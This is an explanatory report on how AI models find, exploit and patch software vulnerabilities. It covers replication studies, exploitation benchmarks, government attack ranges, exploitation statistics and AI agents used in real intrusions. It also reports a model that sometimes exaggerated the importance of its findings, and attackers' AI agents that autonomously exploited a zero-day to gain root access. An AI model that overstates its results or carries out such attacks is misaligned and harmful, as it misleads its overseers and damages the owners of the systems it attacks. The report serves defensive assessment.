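AISLE, which sells an AI system for finding and repairing software flaws, tested whether models could recognize a flaw that Mythos Preview had used to take over a server. According to Fort's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, the company cut the faulty function out of FreeBSD's file-sharing code and showed it to eight models. AISLE told them that the function handles data from the network and that the sender chooses the length of one field, then asked each model once to assess the code. All eight spotted the flaw. The smallest model uses 3.6 billion parameters at a time and costs $0.11 per million tokens (fragments of words).

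The models differed much more on the 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw. One of the eight explained it completely and another explained most of it. A model that had done well on FreeBSD called the OpenBSD code "robust".

AISLE also asked the models about exploiting the flaw, after telling them which defences FreeBSD lacked. The attack needed more space than the flaw provided, so Mythos Preview had delivered it in 15 pieces. None of the other models suggested this, but several suggested other solutions, which AISLE did not test. Fort acknowledges that the experiments do not show small models finding and exploiting the flaw from beginning to end.

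A reader, Chase Brower, then found that one of the small models still reported the flaw when he gave it the patched function. AISLE responded by showing six models both versions, three times each. They reported a flaw in all 18 runs on the faulty version and in 12 of the 18 on the patched one, so a warning was only 1.5 times as likely when the flaw was present. Only GPT-OSS-120b was right every time. The same models would probably raise fewer false alarms about ordinary code, because a patched function looks very similar to a faulty one. AISLE's original test could not have revealed these false alarms because it included no sound code from FreeBSD.

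### Why recognition is not search

The false alarms that worried Schneier and Lie matter more when flaws are rare. A model that always recognises a flawed function but also flags 20% of sound ones would score 100% on a test that supplies only the flawed function. On a whole program of 10,000 functions, only one of them flawed, it would produce one correct warning and about 2,000 false alarms.

| False-alarm rate | False alarms | Chance that a warning is right | Time to check them at ten minutes each |
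|---|---|---|---|
| 67%, as on AISLE's patched function | 6,666 | 0.015% | 1,111 hours |
| 20% | 2,000 | 0.05% | 333 hours |
| 2% | 200 | 0.5% | 33 hours |
| 0.1% | 10 | 9% | 1.7 hours |

Fort argues that cheap models can make up for lower intelligence by scanning everything. If each function takes 1,000 tokens, the smallest model could read the whole program for about $1.10, but people would then need two months of full-time work to check the warnings at the 20% rate. An automatic check at $1 per warning would cost $2,000 instead, which is why Fort considers the system around the model more valuable than the model itself.

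That is a reasonable conclusion for memory errors, since a sanitizer can confirm them. But a person or a model still has to build the program and write an input that triggers each suspected flaw. AISLE did not test whether the small models could do this.

### The same flaws in whole files

The results in Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) were much weaker. Semgrep, which sells code-scanning tools, gave five public models a file and a simple instruction to find the vulnerability in it. It ran each model eight times on each of the two flaws, then repeated the test with the models seeing only the faulty function. The whole-file columns count runs in which the model named the right function as its main finding, and the numbers in brackets count runs that mentioned it less prominently. For the OpenBSD function on its own, the table counts runs that identified at least two of the flaw's three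 components.

| Model | FreeBSD, whole file | FreeBSD, function only | OpenBSD, whole file | OpenBSD, function only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 (7) | 8 | 0 (0) | 8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2 (0) | 8 | 0 (2) | 6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 (0) | 8 | 0 (0) | 0 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 0 (1) | 7 | 1 (7) | 8 |

The table omits DeepSeek R1 because Semgrep's summary and its detailed scores give different results for that model on single functions. The other four models ranked the right function first in three of their 64 whole-file runs.

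Semgrep's strict scoring makes some of these results look worse than they were. In seven of its eight FreeBSD runs, Opus 4.6 first named the wrong function, then corrected itself. A human reviewer who read those reports to the end would have found the flaw. The strict rule is still useful as a warning, because a reviewer with hundreds of reports may not read each one to the end.

Vidoc Security, another company that sells software for finding flaws, got much better results from two of the same models. *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* describes the company's tests, which used opencode, a free coding agent. The model first divided a file into chunks, 42 of them in the FreeBSD case. A separate agent then examined each chunk and could read the rest of the project to check possible flaws. Vidoc ran each model three times on each flaw.

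| Flaw | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| FreeBSD file server | Found in 3 of 3 | Found in 3 of 3 |
| Botan, a cryptography library | Found in 3 of 3 | Found in 3 of 3 |
| OpenBSD, 27 years old | Found in 3 of 3 | Found in 0 of 3 |
| FFmpeg, 16 years old | Partial | Partial |
| wolfSSL, a cryptography library | Partial | Partial |

"Partial" means the model gave useful information about the right area of the code but missed the flaw. Scanning a file cost less than $30.

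Opus 4.6 found the OpenBSD flaw in all three of Vidoc's runs but never mentioned it in Semgrep's eight whole-file runs. If the two methods were equally effective, all three successes would fall in Vidoc's runs by chance only once in 165 times. Vidoc's scaffold probably made the difference by having the model look closely at every part of the file.

Vidoc's search was easier than Anthropic's in one respect, because Vidoc chose files it knew contained a flaw. It also did not publish how many false reports it got from the other chunks. A method that found the flaw in chunk 30 but reported false flaws in the other 41 would get the same verdict as one that reported only the real flaw.

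Semgrep later reached a similar view of scaffolds after testing models on flaws like the one that exposed strangers' albums on the photo website, according to SC Magazine UK. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run), did better with a bare prompt than Anthropic's models did in the company's own coding agent. But the largest differences were between bare prompts and models with a good scaffold, not between models.

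### New flaws from public models

Someone trying to reproduce the discovery of a known flaw can unintentionally give the AI the answer. Finding new flaws avoids this problem. In work published on the blog of APNIC, the internet address registry for the Asia-Pacific region, security researcher Niels Provos reproduced earlier findings and found new flaws. Provos himself had added the code that contained the OpenBSD flaw in 1998.

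Provos's free framework, IronCurtain, has one agent decide what to investigate next while others read code, form hypotheses and test them by running programs. Its first attempt, using Claude Sonnet 4.6, identified the OpenBSD flaw but could not demonstrate it. He then steered Opus 4.6 by hand. The model wrote a small fuzzer for the faulty function, used it to find the rare values that trigger the error, and then crashed a virtual machine running OpenBSD. A public model could therefore do the work with an expert's help, which is a weaker result than Anthropic had claimed for Mythos Preview.

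After Provos improved the framework, it found previously unreported flaws and other significant bugs in four widely used projects that people had fuzzed for years. Opus 4.6 found one in a media framework but needed some human guidance to prove it on the complete program. In another project, the open-weight GLM 5.1 found an 18-year-old memory error and confirmed it with a sanitizer. Each investigation cost $30 to $150. Provos withheld the projects' names while their maintainers prepared fixes, so readers had to take his findings on trust, as they had with Anthropic's.

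Provos did not complete an exploit for the 18-year-old flaw. Claude Opus 4.7 refused to write one, and when he divided the work into seven steps, it stopped after two. Forecasters can learn something about Anthropic's safeguards from the refusal, but very little about the model's ability. The choice of model also mattered, since a smaller one he tried could not run the workflow at all.

The UK government, which had no security product to promote, also tried frontier models on its own code. The trial uncovered a real flaw that let any outsider run programs on one of the government's automated build machines by posting a specially written comment.

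Companies with access to Mythos Preview had mixed experiences. About 30% of the findings Palo Alto Networks got from Mythos Preview and two other models were false, according to Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026), though the share fell as the company gave the models more information about its products. The 30% rate is over three times the error rate among the reports Anthropic's reviewers had assessed by May. XBOW found Mythos Preview good at discovering vulnerabilities but less good at validating exploits, and said it sometimes exaggerated how much a finding mattered in practice.

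Public models could clearly do the same kind of work, but none of these tests measured how much better Mythos Preview was at finding flaws. Epoch AI, a research group, points out that no benchmark for finding vulnerabilities in source code was still hard enough to tell the best models apart. It remained unknown how many more flaws Mythos Preview would find for the same money.

### Three models and 121 issues

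Mitchell (2026), in *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws*, reports that the security company Echo later compared Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and the open-weight GLM-5.3 by running them on three open-source projects with the same scaffold and checks. The models produced 446 findings. After Echo removed duplicates, false alarms, documented behaviour and flaws that no attacker could reach, 121 distinct issues remained.

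| Found by | Issues |
|---|---|
| One model only | 100 |
| Two models | 20 |
| All three | 1 |

Mythos 5.1 found the most issues and cost $303 to run, compared with $30 for GPT-5.6 Sol and $22 for GLM-5.3. But each of the cheaper models found issues that it missed. On average, a defender who fixed everything one model reported would have fixed only about 16% of what another model reported.

So little overlap suggests that all three models missed many flaws. Ecologists use the same reasoning to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch some, mark them, release them and catch some more. If few fish in the second catch have marks, the lake must contain many that nobody has caught. A formula by the statistician Anne Chao gives a minimum for the number never caught. It uses *f*₁, the number found exactly once, and *f*₂, the number found exactly twice. For three searches it is:

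unfound flaws ≥ *f*₁² ÷ (3 × *f*₂) = 100² ÷ (3 × 20) ≈ 167

With a very large number of searches, the 3 becomes a 2, which would give 250 here. That is too high for only three models.

To derive the formula, suppose there are *N* flaws and each model has the same chance *p* of finding each one. On average, all three models miss *N*(1 − *p*)³ flaws, exactly one model finds 3*Np*(1 − *p*)², and exactly two find 3*Np*²(1 − *p*). The square of the second expression, divided by three times the third, equals *N*(1 − *p*)³, the number all three missed. If some flaws are harder to find than others, the formula underestimates the number missed, because the hardest flaws add a lot to that number and very little to the other two counts.

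Echo's counts imply that *p* is one in six. The expected number of issues found by all three models is then 1.3, close to the actual number, one. The total would be at least 288 issues, and the three models together would have found at most 42% of them. With counts this small, sampling error alone could put the minimum number of unfound issues anywhere from about 90 to 300.

The estimate also depends on assumptions that may be wrong, including that all 121 issues are real. A false issue that survived Echo's checks would probably come from a single model, which would inflate *f*₁, a number the formula squares.

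| Single-model issues that are real | Minimum number unfound | Minimum total |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 167 | 288 |
| 75 | 94 | 190 |
| 50 | 42 | 113 |

The formula also assumes that one model finding a flaw doesn't change the chance that another will find it. The estimate is too low if the models tend to overlook the same flaws, and too high if they specialise in different ones, because their findings then overlap less. Specialisation is plausible here, since no model led on all three projects. Combining the projects adds further error, because flaws may have been much easier to find in one project than in another.

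Echo's researcher concluded that the models find almost entirely different flaws, so a defender using one might never see a flaw that an attacker finds with another. That warning is sound, but the experiment does not show that the models differ in which flaws they can find. Mitchell mentions no repeated runs, and two runs of a single model can also differ greatly. In Sean Heelan's test, for example, o3 found the same flaw in only eight of 100 identical attempts. To find out, Echo would need to run each model several times and check whether the findings overlap less between models than between runs of the same model.

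### Exploiting Chrome's JavaScript engine

Researchers measured exploitation more carefully than discovery, because a grading program can check whether an exploit works. David Brumley, whose group had built Mayhem, helped create *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026), a benchmark of 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. *ExploitBench* gave each model the vulnerable source code, a description of the flaw and the patch that fixed it, but no proof of concept. A model had 300 turns, each with some reasoning and one action, and three attempts at every flaw.

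The grader checks 16 abilities in five tiers. For example, to prove that it can read forbidden memory, an exploit must retrieve a random number that the grader has just hidden there, so a model cannot pass by asserting that its exploit works. The table covers three of the nine models and gives the number of flaws for which each model reached each tier at least once.

| Tier | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
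|---|---|---|---|
| Ran the faulty code | 41 | 41 | 41 |
| Triggered the flaw | 37 | 27 | 24 |
| Gained a useful ability inside V8's own sandbox | 35 | 13 | 12 |
| Gained one outside that sandbox | 21 | 2 | 0 |
| Ran its own code | 18 | 0 | 0 |

All three models could read a patch and reach the flaw, and most could make some use of it. Only Mythos Preview regularly escaped V8's sandbox. In a second set of runs, the researchers' software prompted the models to keep going or to finish in time, and Mythos Preview exploited 16 flaws. Cheng and colleagues combine the two sets to get 21 of 41 flaws, counting the best of six attempts at each. A single attempt would have succeeded on roughly 30% of the flaws. An attempt cost $204 on average, so the 123 attempts in the main test cost about $25,000, or $1,400 for each flaw exploited.

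V8's sandbox and other defences were on, which makes this a harder test than the Firefox experiment with 181 successes. But the models attacked the engine by itself, without the outer sandbox that separates a browser tab from the rest of the computer. Anthropic ran its own models and gave the transcripts to Lee and Brumley, who verified the results. Some of the flaws had public exploits, and remembering them may have helped the models, but that does not explain everything. For one flaw, the public exploits worked only some of the time, and Mythos Preview built a reliable one using a plan that Lee had discussed privately with another expert and dismissed as too complicated.

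### 898 tasks, mostly without defences

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tested a wider range of software. Its benchmark has 898 known flaws: 520 in ordinary programs, 185 in V8 and 193 in the Linux kernel. For each flaw, the model gets an input that triggers it and two hours to run code that the system should forbid. A model that succeeds gets a secret code, and another AI agent then judges whether it exploited the intended flaw. For the main results, the researchers switched off standard defences such as memory shuffling. They then switched the defences on and had each model retry the tasks it had solved.

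| Model | Intended flaw, defences off | Any flaw, defences off | Intended flaw, defences on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 157 | 226 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 210 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 65 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15 | 36 | 0 |

Ordinary defences stopped 71% of Mythos Preview's exploits and 82% of GPT-5.5's. With the defences on, Mythos Preview solved 5% of the 898 tasks. Even a perfect attacker might not solve all 898, because some flaws may be impossible to exploit. The two-hour limit also limited how many tasks the model solved, and in a longer test it was still solving new ones after six hours.

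Mythos Preview's lead over GPT-5.5 depends on what counts as a success. Mythos Preview exploited 31% more of the intended flaws, but its lead shrinks to 8% if any route to the secret code counts. An attacker would not care which flaw worked. GPT-5.5 did better on the Linux kernel, with 22 successes to Mythos Preview's 12.

Academic researchers designed the test, but their co-authors include staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Anthropic ran the Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 trials with a Claude model as the only judge, while two judges from different companies assessed the other models. Mythos Preview also had slightly different instructions. These differences could easily affect a comparison between 157 and 120, but not one between 157 and 15.

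### Attacks on simulated company networks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests whether models can carry out a whole attack. One of its simulated networks, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines and a 32-step attack route built into it that would take a human expert around 20 hours. The Decoder reports that in April, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the route, succeeding in three of ten attempts. By May, AISI had tested a later version of Mythos Preview, which succeeded in six of ten attempts and also completed a second network, Cooling Tower, in three of ten. With so few attempts, chance could explain the rise from three to six. GPT-5.5 had also completed The Last Ones in three of ten attempts.

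These networks were easy targets in that they had no defenders watching, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off alarms. A success showed that a model could take over a small, badly protected network after somebody had given it a way in.

AISI's newest test removes some of those advantages. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reports that the Zero Energy network has stronger security and no planted route. AISI built it with the security company SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design. The models started with a connection to the network but no password, and had to gain administrative control of the part that held the fictional company's research. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's newest model succeeded in all 12 runs. That result is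 consistent with a true success rate as low as 74%, which would still be very high for a task that the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never completed.

GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429, according to *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026). The five hours in Constantin's headline may refer to an unusually fast run. Both models worked without human help, designing experiments and building their own tools.

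Zorz also lists weaknesses in the network's defences. Automated protection ran on its machines, but nobody responded to alarms, and 15 hours would give a good security team a long time to notice an intruder. Credential Guard, a Windows feature that protects stored passwords, was off because it did not work well in the simulation. The software lacked security patches from September 2026 onwards. A mistake in the router's settings also let the models reach protected machines without first breaking into the outer ones. Zero Energy comes closer than AISI's earlier networks to testing a complete attack on a defended target, but it does not show how the models would do against human defenders who respond to the attack.

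### How long Mythos Preview's lead lasted

By the end of May, outsiders using public models had reproduced much of Anthropic's work on finding flaws, though usually with help in choosing where to look. They had not reproduced its reliable exploitation of flaws. AISLE, Vidoc and Provos had not completed the FreeBSD exploit or any other. The best result for a public model on ExploitBench was two flaws out of 41, according to The Decoder. Cheng and colleagues expected models with Mythos Preview's abilities to become widely available in six to 12 months.

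Rival labs caught up faster than that. GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview's first result in network attacks within weeks. In July, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test by the UK institute and its American counterpart, found that the most capable models fully exploited 20 of the 41 ExploitBench flaws on average. In September, The Hacker News' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 100% on ExploitBench as OpenAI Blocks PoC Exploit Requests* (2026) reported a perfect score for OpenAI's model. Mythos Preview's clear lead on this benchmark had lasted about four months.

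GPT-6 Astra also improved on GPT-5.6 Sol in tasks without planted flaws. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the outside evaluator Irregular, used challenges on real software and hardware, some of which required finding a new flaw. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, compared with 14%, 15% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any in the hardest category. In November, Bot Mutiny relayed OpenAI's figure of 48.5% for GPT-6 Cyber on ExploitGym, almost three times Mythos Preview's 17.5% in May. OpenAI ran that test itself, and a longer time limit could explain part of the difference.

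Attackers could not freely use these models, however. At GPT-6 Astra's release, OpenAI limited it to reviewing and patching code and blocked requests for exploits, while most of the tests used models with their safeguards switched off. Open-weight models are a better guide to what an attacker can use without permission. In the July test, the open-weight Kimi K3 exploited none of the 41 V8 flaws. It still scored 32% overall on ExploitBench, because the benchmark gives credit for partial progress. A reader could easily mistake that score for the share of flaws exploited. Kimi K3 did complete The Last Ones in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not block the attempts.

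In AISI's tests, open-weight models were about four months behind the leading models on individual tasks and, The Decoder reports, about seven months behind on The Last Ones. If the seven-month lag also applied to exploitation, an open-weight model would match Mythos Preview's April performance by about November 2026. AISI cautions that its measurements don't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made.

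## Whether the discoveries changed attacks and patching

Harm depends on how many of the new flaws attackers use and whether system owners install the patches first, so a model's success against a test machine does no harm by itself. Several companies that track attacks have published figures for 2026. Nearly all of them sell threat data or security products, so they have a financial interest in how customers see the danger.

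### The 14 exploited flaws

*State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) combined two lists of flaws whose discovery was credited to AI. Attackers had exploited 14 of the 1,061 flaws, or 1.3%. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.8% to 2.2%. Garrity compared this with 1.4% for all flaws in the first half of the year, and concluded that AI-found flaws were not inherently more likely to attract attackers and that people had overhyped the danger.

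The two rates measure different things. To get 1.4%, Garrity took all 495 flaws that VulnCheck, his employer, newly listed as exploited and divided that total by the number of new CVEs, which must have been about 35,000. But VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026), the longer version of the report, shows that 148 of the 495 had been public for more than a year before the first evidence of an attack, so at most 347 could have been new. Garrity also counted roughly 200 new CVEs that attackers exploited within 31 days. The rate for new flaws was therefore between about 0.6% and 1%. Attackers may have used AI-found flaws up to twice as often as other new ones, although 14 cases are too few to be sure of any difference.

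Any difference may come from where researchers point their tools. Half of the flaws that Google identified as probably found by AI let an attacker remotely run programs on the victim's machine, compared with 26% of other flaws (Mascellino, 2026, *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says*). Google attributed much of this gap to researchers who aim AI agents at critical systems instead of scanning everything.

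Even an exactly equal rate would be weak evidence that AI had no effect. If AI doubled the number of published flaws and attackers still exploited 1.4% of them, the number of exploited flaws would double too. In the first half of 2026, however, new CVEs rose 45% on the previous six months, while newly exploited flaws rose 10%.

The 1,061 flaws, which researchers found with AI and then published, also leave out the cases that matter most, which are flaws that attackers find with AI. An attacker does not file a CVE that credits the model. Most of the labs' own discoveries were missing too, because Anthropic's 23,019 findings had by then produced only 126 CVEs, one of which attackers had exploited.

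Finally, the figures are early. The median exploited flaw in VulnCheck's data had been public for 80 days before anyone saw an attack, so a flaw published in June had hardly any time to enter the count. CyberScoop's *AI-assisted security tools are finding more bugs* (2026) points out that Anthropic began its search programme only in April, and Microsoft and OpenAI began theirs in May. Microsoft's monthly updates then fixed a record 206 flaws in June and 622 in July.

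### Exploited flaws through the summer and autumn

Recorded Future, VulnCheck and Google Threat Intelligence Group all counted more exploited flaws in 2026. Recorded Future's *H1 2026 Malware and Vulnerability Trends* (2026) and VulnCheck's report both cover the first half of the year, while Google's figures run to the end of August.

| Count | Period in 2026 | Exploited flaws | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
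| Garrity | January–June | 495 | Up 10% on the previous six months |
| Recorded Future | January–June | 215 | Up 34% on a year earlier |
| Google Threat Intelligence Group | January–August | 141 | Up 67% on the monthly average for 2025 |

The totals differ because each company looks in different places. A third of VulnCheck's 495 flaws were in systems for managing websites, many in small add-ons for WordPress. VulnCheck also runs decoy machines that record attacks. Attackers used 61 of the 495 flaws against the decoys, and only 12 of those 61 were on the US government's list of known exploited vulnerabilities. A flaw may be missing from such a list because nobody was watching for attacks that used it.

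Google's data give the clearest sign of a change in which flaws attackers use. *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Markovic, 2026) reports that attackers exploited 28 flaws that Google rates high-risk in all of 2025 and 75 in the first eight months of 2026. The monthly average rose by about seven, which accounts for the whole rise in Google's count.

Most of the rise came from N-days (flaws that are already public). Google counted about 11 exploited zero-days a month in 2026, up from eight in 2025, while exploited N-days rose from between two and three a month to between six and seven. Google's researchers thought it "possible" that attackers were using AI to study patches and published proofs of concept. This fits what the models do well in tests, but the statistics would look the same if attackers just had more new flaws to choose from.

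The number of zero-days exploited also jumped in August, to 22, from an average of about nine a month over the previous seven months, which was hardly more than in 2025. A rise that large would rarely happen by chance, but attackers often use several zero-days in one campaign, so a single busy group can distort a month's count. Including August, the 2026 average is 11 a month, which would give about 132 for the year, compared with the 100 that Google Threat Intelligence Group counted in 2023 and the 78 it counted in 2024.

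Attackers also appear to be getting faster. VulnCheck found that the median time from a flaw's publication to its first known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026. But the quickest attacks did not become more common. The share of flaws with evidence of exploitation by the day of publication fell from 29% to 23%, and the number exploited within 31 days was near 200, as in comparable periods of 2024 and 2025. The speed-up must therefore have come from flaws that had been public for more than a month.

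For the third quarter, the security company Rapid7 reports much shorter times. It found that attackers exploited high-severity flaws within three days on average (Townsend, 2026, *High-Severity Flaws Exploited in Three Days as Ransomware Dominates Q3*) and that 71% of all exploitation began within a week of disclosure (Pogorelec, 2026, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*). Recorded Future's median for the first half of the year was 31 days, with only 38% of flaws exploited before publication or within a week of it. These numbers don't show a trend from 80 days to three, because each company follows a different set of flaws. Only a series from one company, such as VulnCheck's 120 and 80 days, shows a change over time.

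### Attacks that need no new flaw

Recorded Future argues that AI mostly added to established methods in the first half of 2026. Of the 215 exploited flaws it counted, 53 dated from before 2025 and 17 from 2020 or earlier. One campaign used the same six tools with 13 flaws, the oldest from 2016. Attackers who can still get in through flaws that old have little reason to buy new ones. Ransomware gangs also continued to trick people into running malicious commands and to misuse ordinary administration software.

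The number of new flaws is also a poor guide to the number of attacks. Google observed attacks on only 0.23% of the CVEs published in 2026. Rapid7 found signs of AI in 8% of the incidents it tracked in the third quarter. The true share is probably higher, because a stolen password works the same way whether or not the attacker used AI, and investigators seldom see the attacker's computer.

Criminals reuse old flaws, which is a good reason not to expect attacks to grow as fast as discoveries. But they do so partly because finding new flaws used to require scarce experts, so their past behavior is a weaker guide to what attackers will do once new exploits become easy to develop. The spying campaign that Anthropic reported in 2025 relied on ordinary tools, but some of the groups that investigators caught in 2026 did not.

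### The Linux kernel and Copy Fail

Discovery changed most visibly in the Linux kernel. TechSpot (2026) describes a graph by kernel maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman that shows about 500 CVEs per release from version 6.9 to 6.19, about 1,000 for 7.0 and more than 1,500 for 7.2. TechSpot puts the current level at nearly 2,000 and attributes most of the recent discoveries to AI.

Most of these CVEs are low priority or affect obsolete drivers that few machines load, but that is not reason enough to dismiss them all. According to The Hacker News' *OpenAI AI Pipeline Generates 948 Linux Root Escalation Exploits in 30-Hour Run* (2026), OpenAI's agents turned more than half of the kernel flaws they had reproduced into working exploits in a 30-hour run. Those were different flaws, but the result suggests that "low priority" ratings partly reflected how much work an exploit used to take. The surge also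 includes more serious flaws and software other than Linux. Epoch AI found that the number of CVEs rated high or critical in June 2026 was more than 3.5 times the monthly record from before the Mythos Preview announcement, though these ratings often overstate severity.

Copy Fail, a Linux kernel flaw that lets an ordinary user gain root access, became public on 29 April 2026. It came from a logic error in the kernel's encryption code, so a tool that looks only for memory errors would have missed it. Techzine's *It's raining Linux vulnerabilities* reports that attackers soon used it on real victims. Researchers at Palo Alto Networks warned that it could also be used to break out of containers. A Red Hat employee had tried this on one of Red Hat's own products and failed.

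The discovery then led people to related flaws. Dirty Frag, a pair of flaws with a similar effect, followed within weeks, and attackers used it too. Its discoverer had to publish early because somebody else had worked out the flaw from a patch that the kernel's developers had added without comment. A variant called Fragnesia appeared just as companies finished protecting themselves against Dirty Frag.

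AI's role in finding Copy Fail is uncertain. VulnCheck's list of products with exploited AI-found flaws includes the Linux kernel, and that entry could refer to Copy Fail. But Techzine credits an AI tool only with finding Fragnesia, which built on a flaw that people had found. Copy Fail is therefore good evidence of how quickly attackers start using a published kernel flaw, but weaker evidence about AI.

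The link between discovery and attacks is clearer for a serious flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software. An AI agent made by the security company Hacktron found the flaw, and BeyondTrust published it in February 2026. Markovic reports that Google saw one group of attackers exploit it within four days and five more within a week. They stole data and installed cryptocurrency miners. Publication gave attackers a few days in which many customers were still exposed. If attackers would otherwise never have found the flaw, those customers would have been safer without the discovery.

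### Zero-day attacks attributed to AI

In May 2026, Google reported the first zero-day exploit that it believed an attacker had developed with AI. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), a criminal group had written a program to bypass the second login step, such as a code sent to a phone, in a popular tool for administering computers. The group planned to use it against many victims, but mistakes in the program probably hindered them. Google alerted the tool's developers.

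Google had high confidence that a model had helped find and exploit the flaw. Its published evidence came from the exploit's code, which had the tidy layout of a textbook example and included an invented severity score. These features are good evidence that a model wrote the exploit, but much weaker evidence that a model found the flaw, because a person could have found it and then asked a model to write the code.

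A case from September is much stronger, because investigators could read the attacker's records. Amazon found the control panel of a hacking operation exposed on the internet without a password. The panel ran Cairn, a free framework for AI agents, and held the operator's instructions and the agents' history. The Hacker News' *Attackers' AI Agents Found a Zero-Day in Medical-Imaging Software* (2026) reports that the operator, whom Amazon linked to China with moderate confidence, supplied a list of targets and the goal of gaining control of a machine, and that the agents chose the methods.

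Zorz (2026) reports in *Open-source AI pentesting framework Cairn keeps turning up in real-world attacks* that the AI agents spent about 16 hours attacking a database server at an East Asian university without success. They then collected some 80 real usernames and tried more than 30,000 combinations of usernames and passwords, which also failed. At another target they found MONAI Label, a program that researchers use to annotate medical scans. About 11 minutes after they began studying it, they were using a previously unknown flaw to write files to the server. In a later session they used the same flaw to gain root access.

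On the ladder of claims, this attack counts as use by real attackers, with little human direction and a zero-day that the agents found themselves. But the target was easy, because MONAI Label requires no login unless its owner turns one on, its newest release was from 2024, and the flaw was a well-known type. Amazon confirmed one break-in and suspected a second. The attack shows that agents no longer need an expert's help to find a new flaw in obscure, poorly protected software, but not that they can do the same to a browser or a bank.

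Zorz notes that Amazon was the fourth security company in about two months to document attackers using Cairn. Markovic (2026) reports in *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* that in November Google described a framework that wrote and launched exploits for already patched flaws without human input. Together, the two reports show that attackers have such tools, but nobody has measured how many do.

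### How fast maintainers fix AI-found flaws

Vulnerability reports began to pile up before the strongest models arrived. Cyber Daily's *AI revolution?* (2026) cites figures from GitHub, the largest host of open-source projects, showing that reported vulnerabilities quadrupled between January and March compared with the previous 90 days. The number of people reporting them a little more than doubled, so each person filed nearly twice as many on average. Linux kernel maintainers said reports rose from two or three a week to between five and ten a day, at least a tenfold increase. In May, Linus Torvalds, who leads Linux, called the kernel's private security mailing list "almost entirely unmanageable".

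Anthropic has the largest public record of repairs, which showed in November that maintainers had patched about one in eight of the findings reported to them. Many of those reports were recent, so the share doesn't show how fast maintainers work. To measure that, Anthropic would need to publish how many of one month's reports maintainers had fixed after 30, 60 and 90 days.

A fix also protects nobody until it is released and installed. MONAI Label's maintainers corrected its source code on 19 October, 41 days after the attacks began, but more than a month later they still had not released an installable version. The flaw had received a CVE with a score of 9.8, and The Hacker News' *Hackers Exploit N-able MailAssure Flaw While AI Agents Exploit MONAI Label Zero-Day* (2026) reports that the US government added it to its list of exploited flaws on 23 November. Government guidance calls for patching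 the most dangerous exploited flaws within three days. Without a patched version, the owners of these servers could only switch on the login or disconnect the machines from the internet.

### AI-written patches

If models can write patches as quickly as they find flaws, maintainers might keep up. 1Password, which sells password-management software, tested this on six serious flaws, including Copy Fail. In Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, in *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, the researchers explain that they chose flaws too recent for the models to have memorised, each of which needed changes in several places. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 made 6,480 attempts. The researchers discarded 400 in which the model had looked for the official patch. 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities*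 (2026) gives the results for the rest:

| Outcome | Share of 6,080 patches |
|---|---|
| Fixed the flaw without harming anything else | 26.0% |
| Fixed the flaw but wrongly changed what the program does | 20.1% |
| Left the flaw open, added a new one, or both | 53.9% |

An attempt cost about $2.50, so a clean patch cost less than $10. It is harder to identify which patch is clean. In the photo app, a bad patch might reject the 200-byte caption in the bug report but still accept one of 100 bytes, which also overflows the 64 bytes the programmer reserved. Anyone who retested the app with the original picture would think the flaw was fixed. More than a third of the patches that did close the flaw were similarly fragile, because they blocked the known route to the dangerous code but left the code in place.

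The test was designed to be harsh. Some of the instructions contained false information about the flaw, to imitate a mistaken bug report. With false information, 15% of patches were clean, compared with 31% when the information had been carefully checked. The two models also graded the patches, and people reviewed the cases where the models disagreed. After publication, critics told 1Password that its restrictions might have held the tools back. The 26% figure is therefore a fair warning about hard flaws and default settings, but a poor estimate for ordinary flaws.

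Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026) reports better results for simpler flaws. The team, which won DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, gave ten combinations of agent and model the 63 planted flaws from the final, with an input that triggered each one. Agents had three attempts at each flaw and saw the error messages when a patch failed. The best combinations repaired about 45 of the 63 (71%), compared with 33 (52%) for a 2025 model under the same conditions.

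The researchers then read all 630 patches. Between 20% and 40% of those that passed every automatic check were wrong, most often because they changed the program's intended behavior. If maintainers accepted 1,000 patches and a fifth were wrong, 200 flaws would appear fixed when they were still open or their patches had caused new problems. Maintainers can lower that number without reading every patch from scratch by having a model choose among patches from several agents. When Team Atlanta did this with three agents, the chosen patch was usually better than any single agent's work.

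### When finding a flaw first protects anyone

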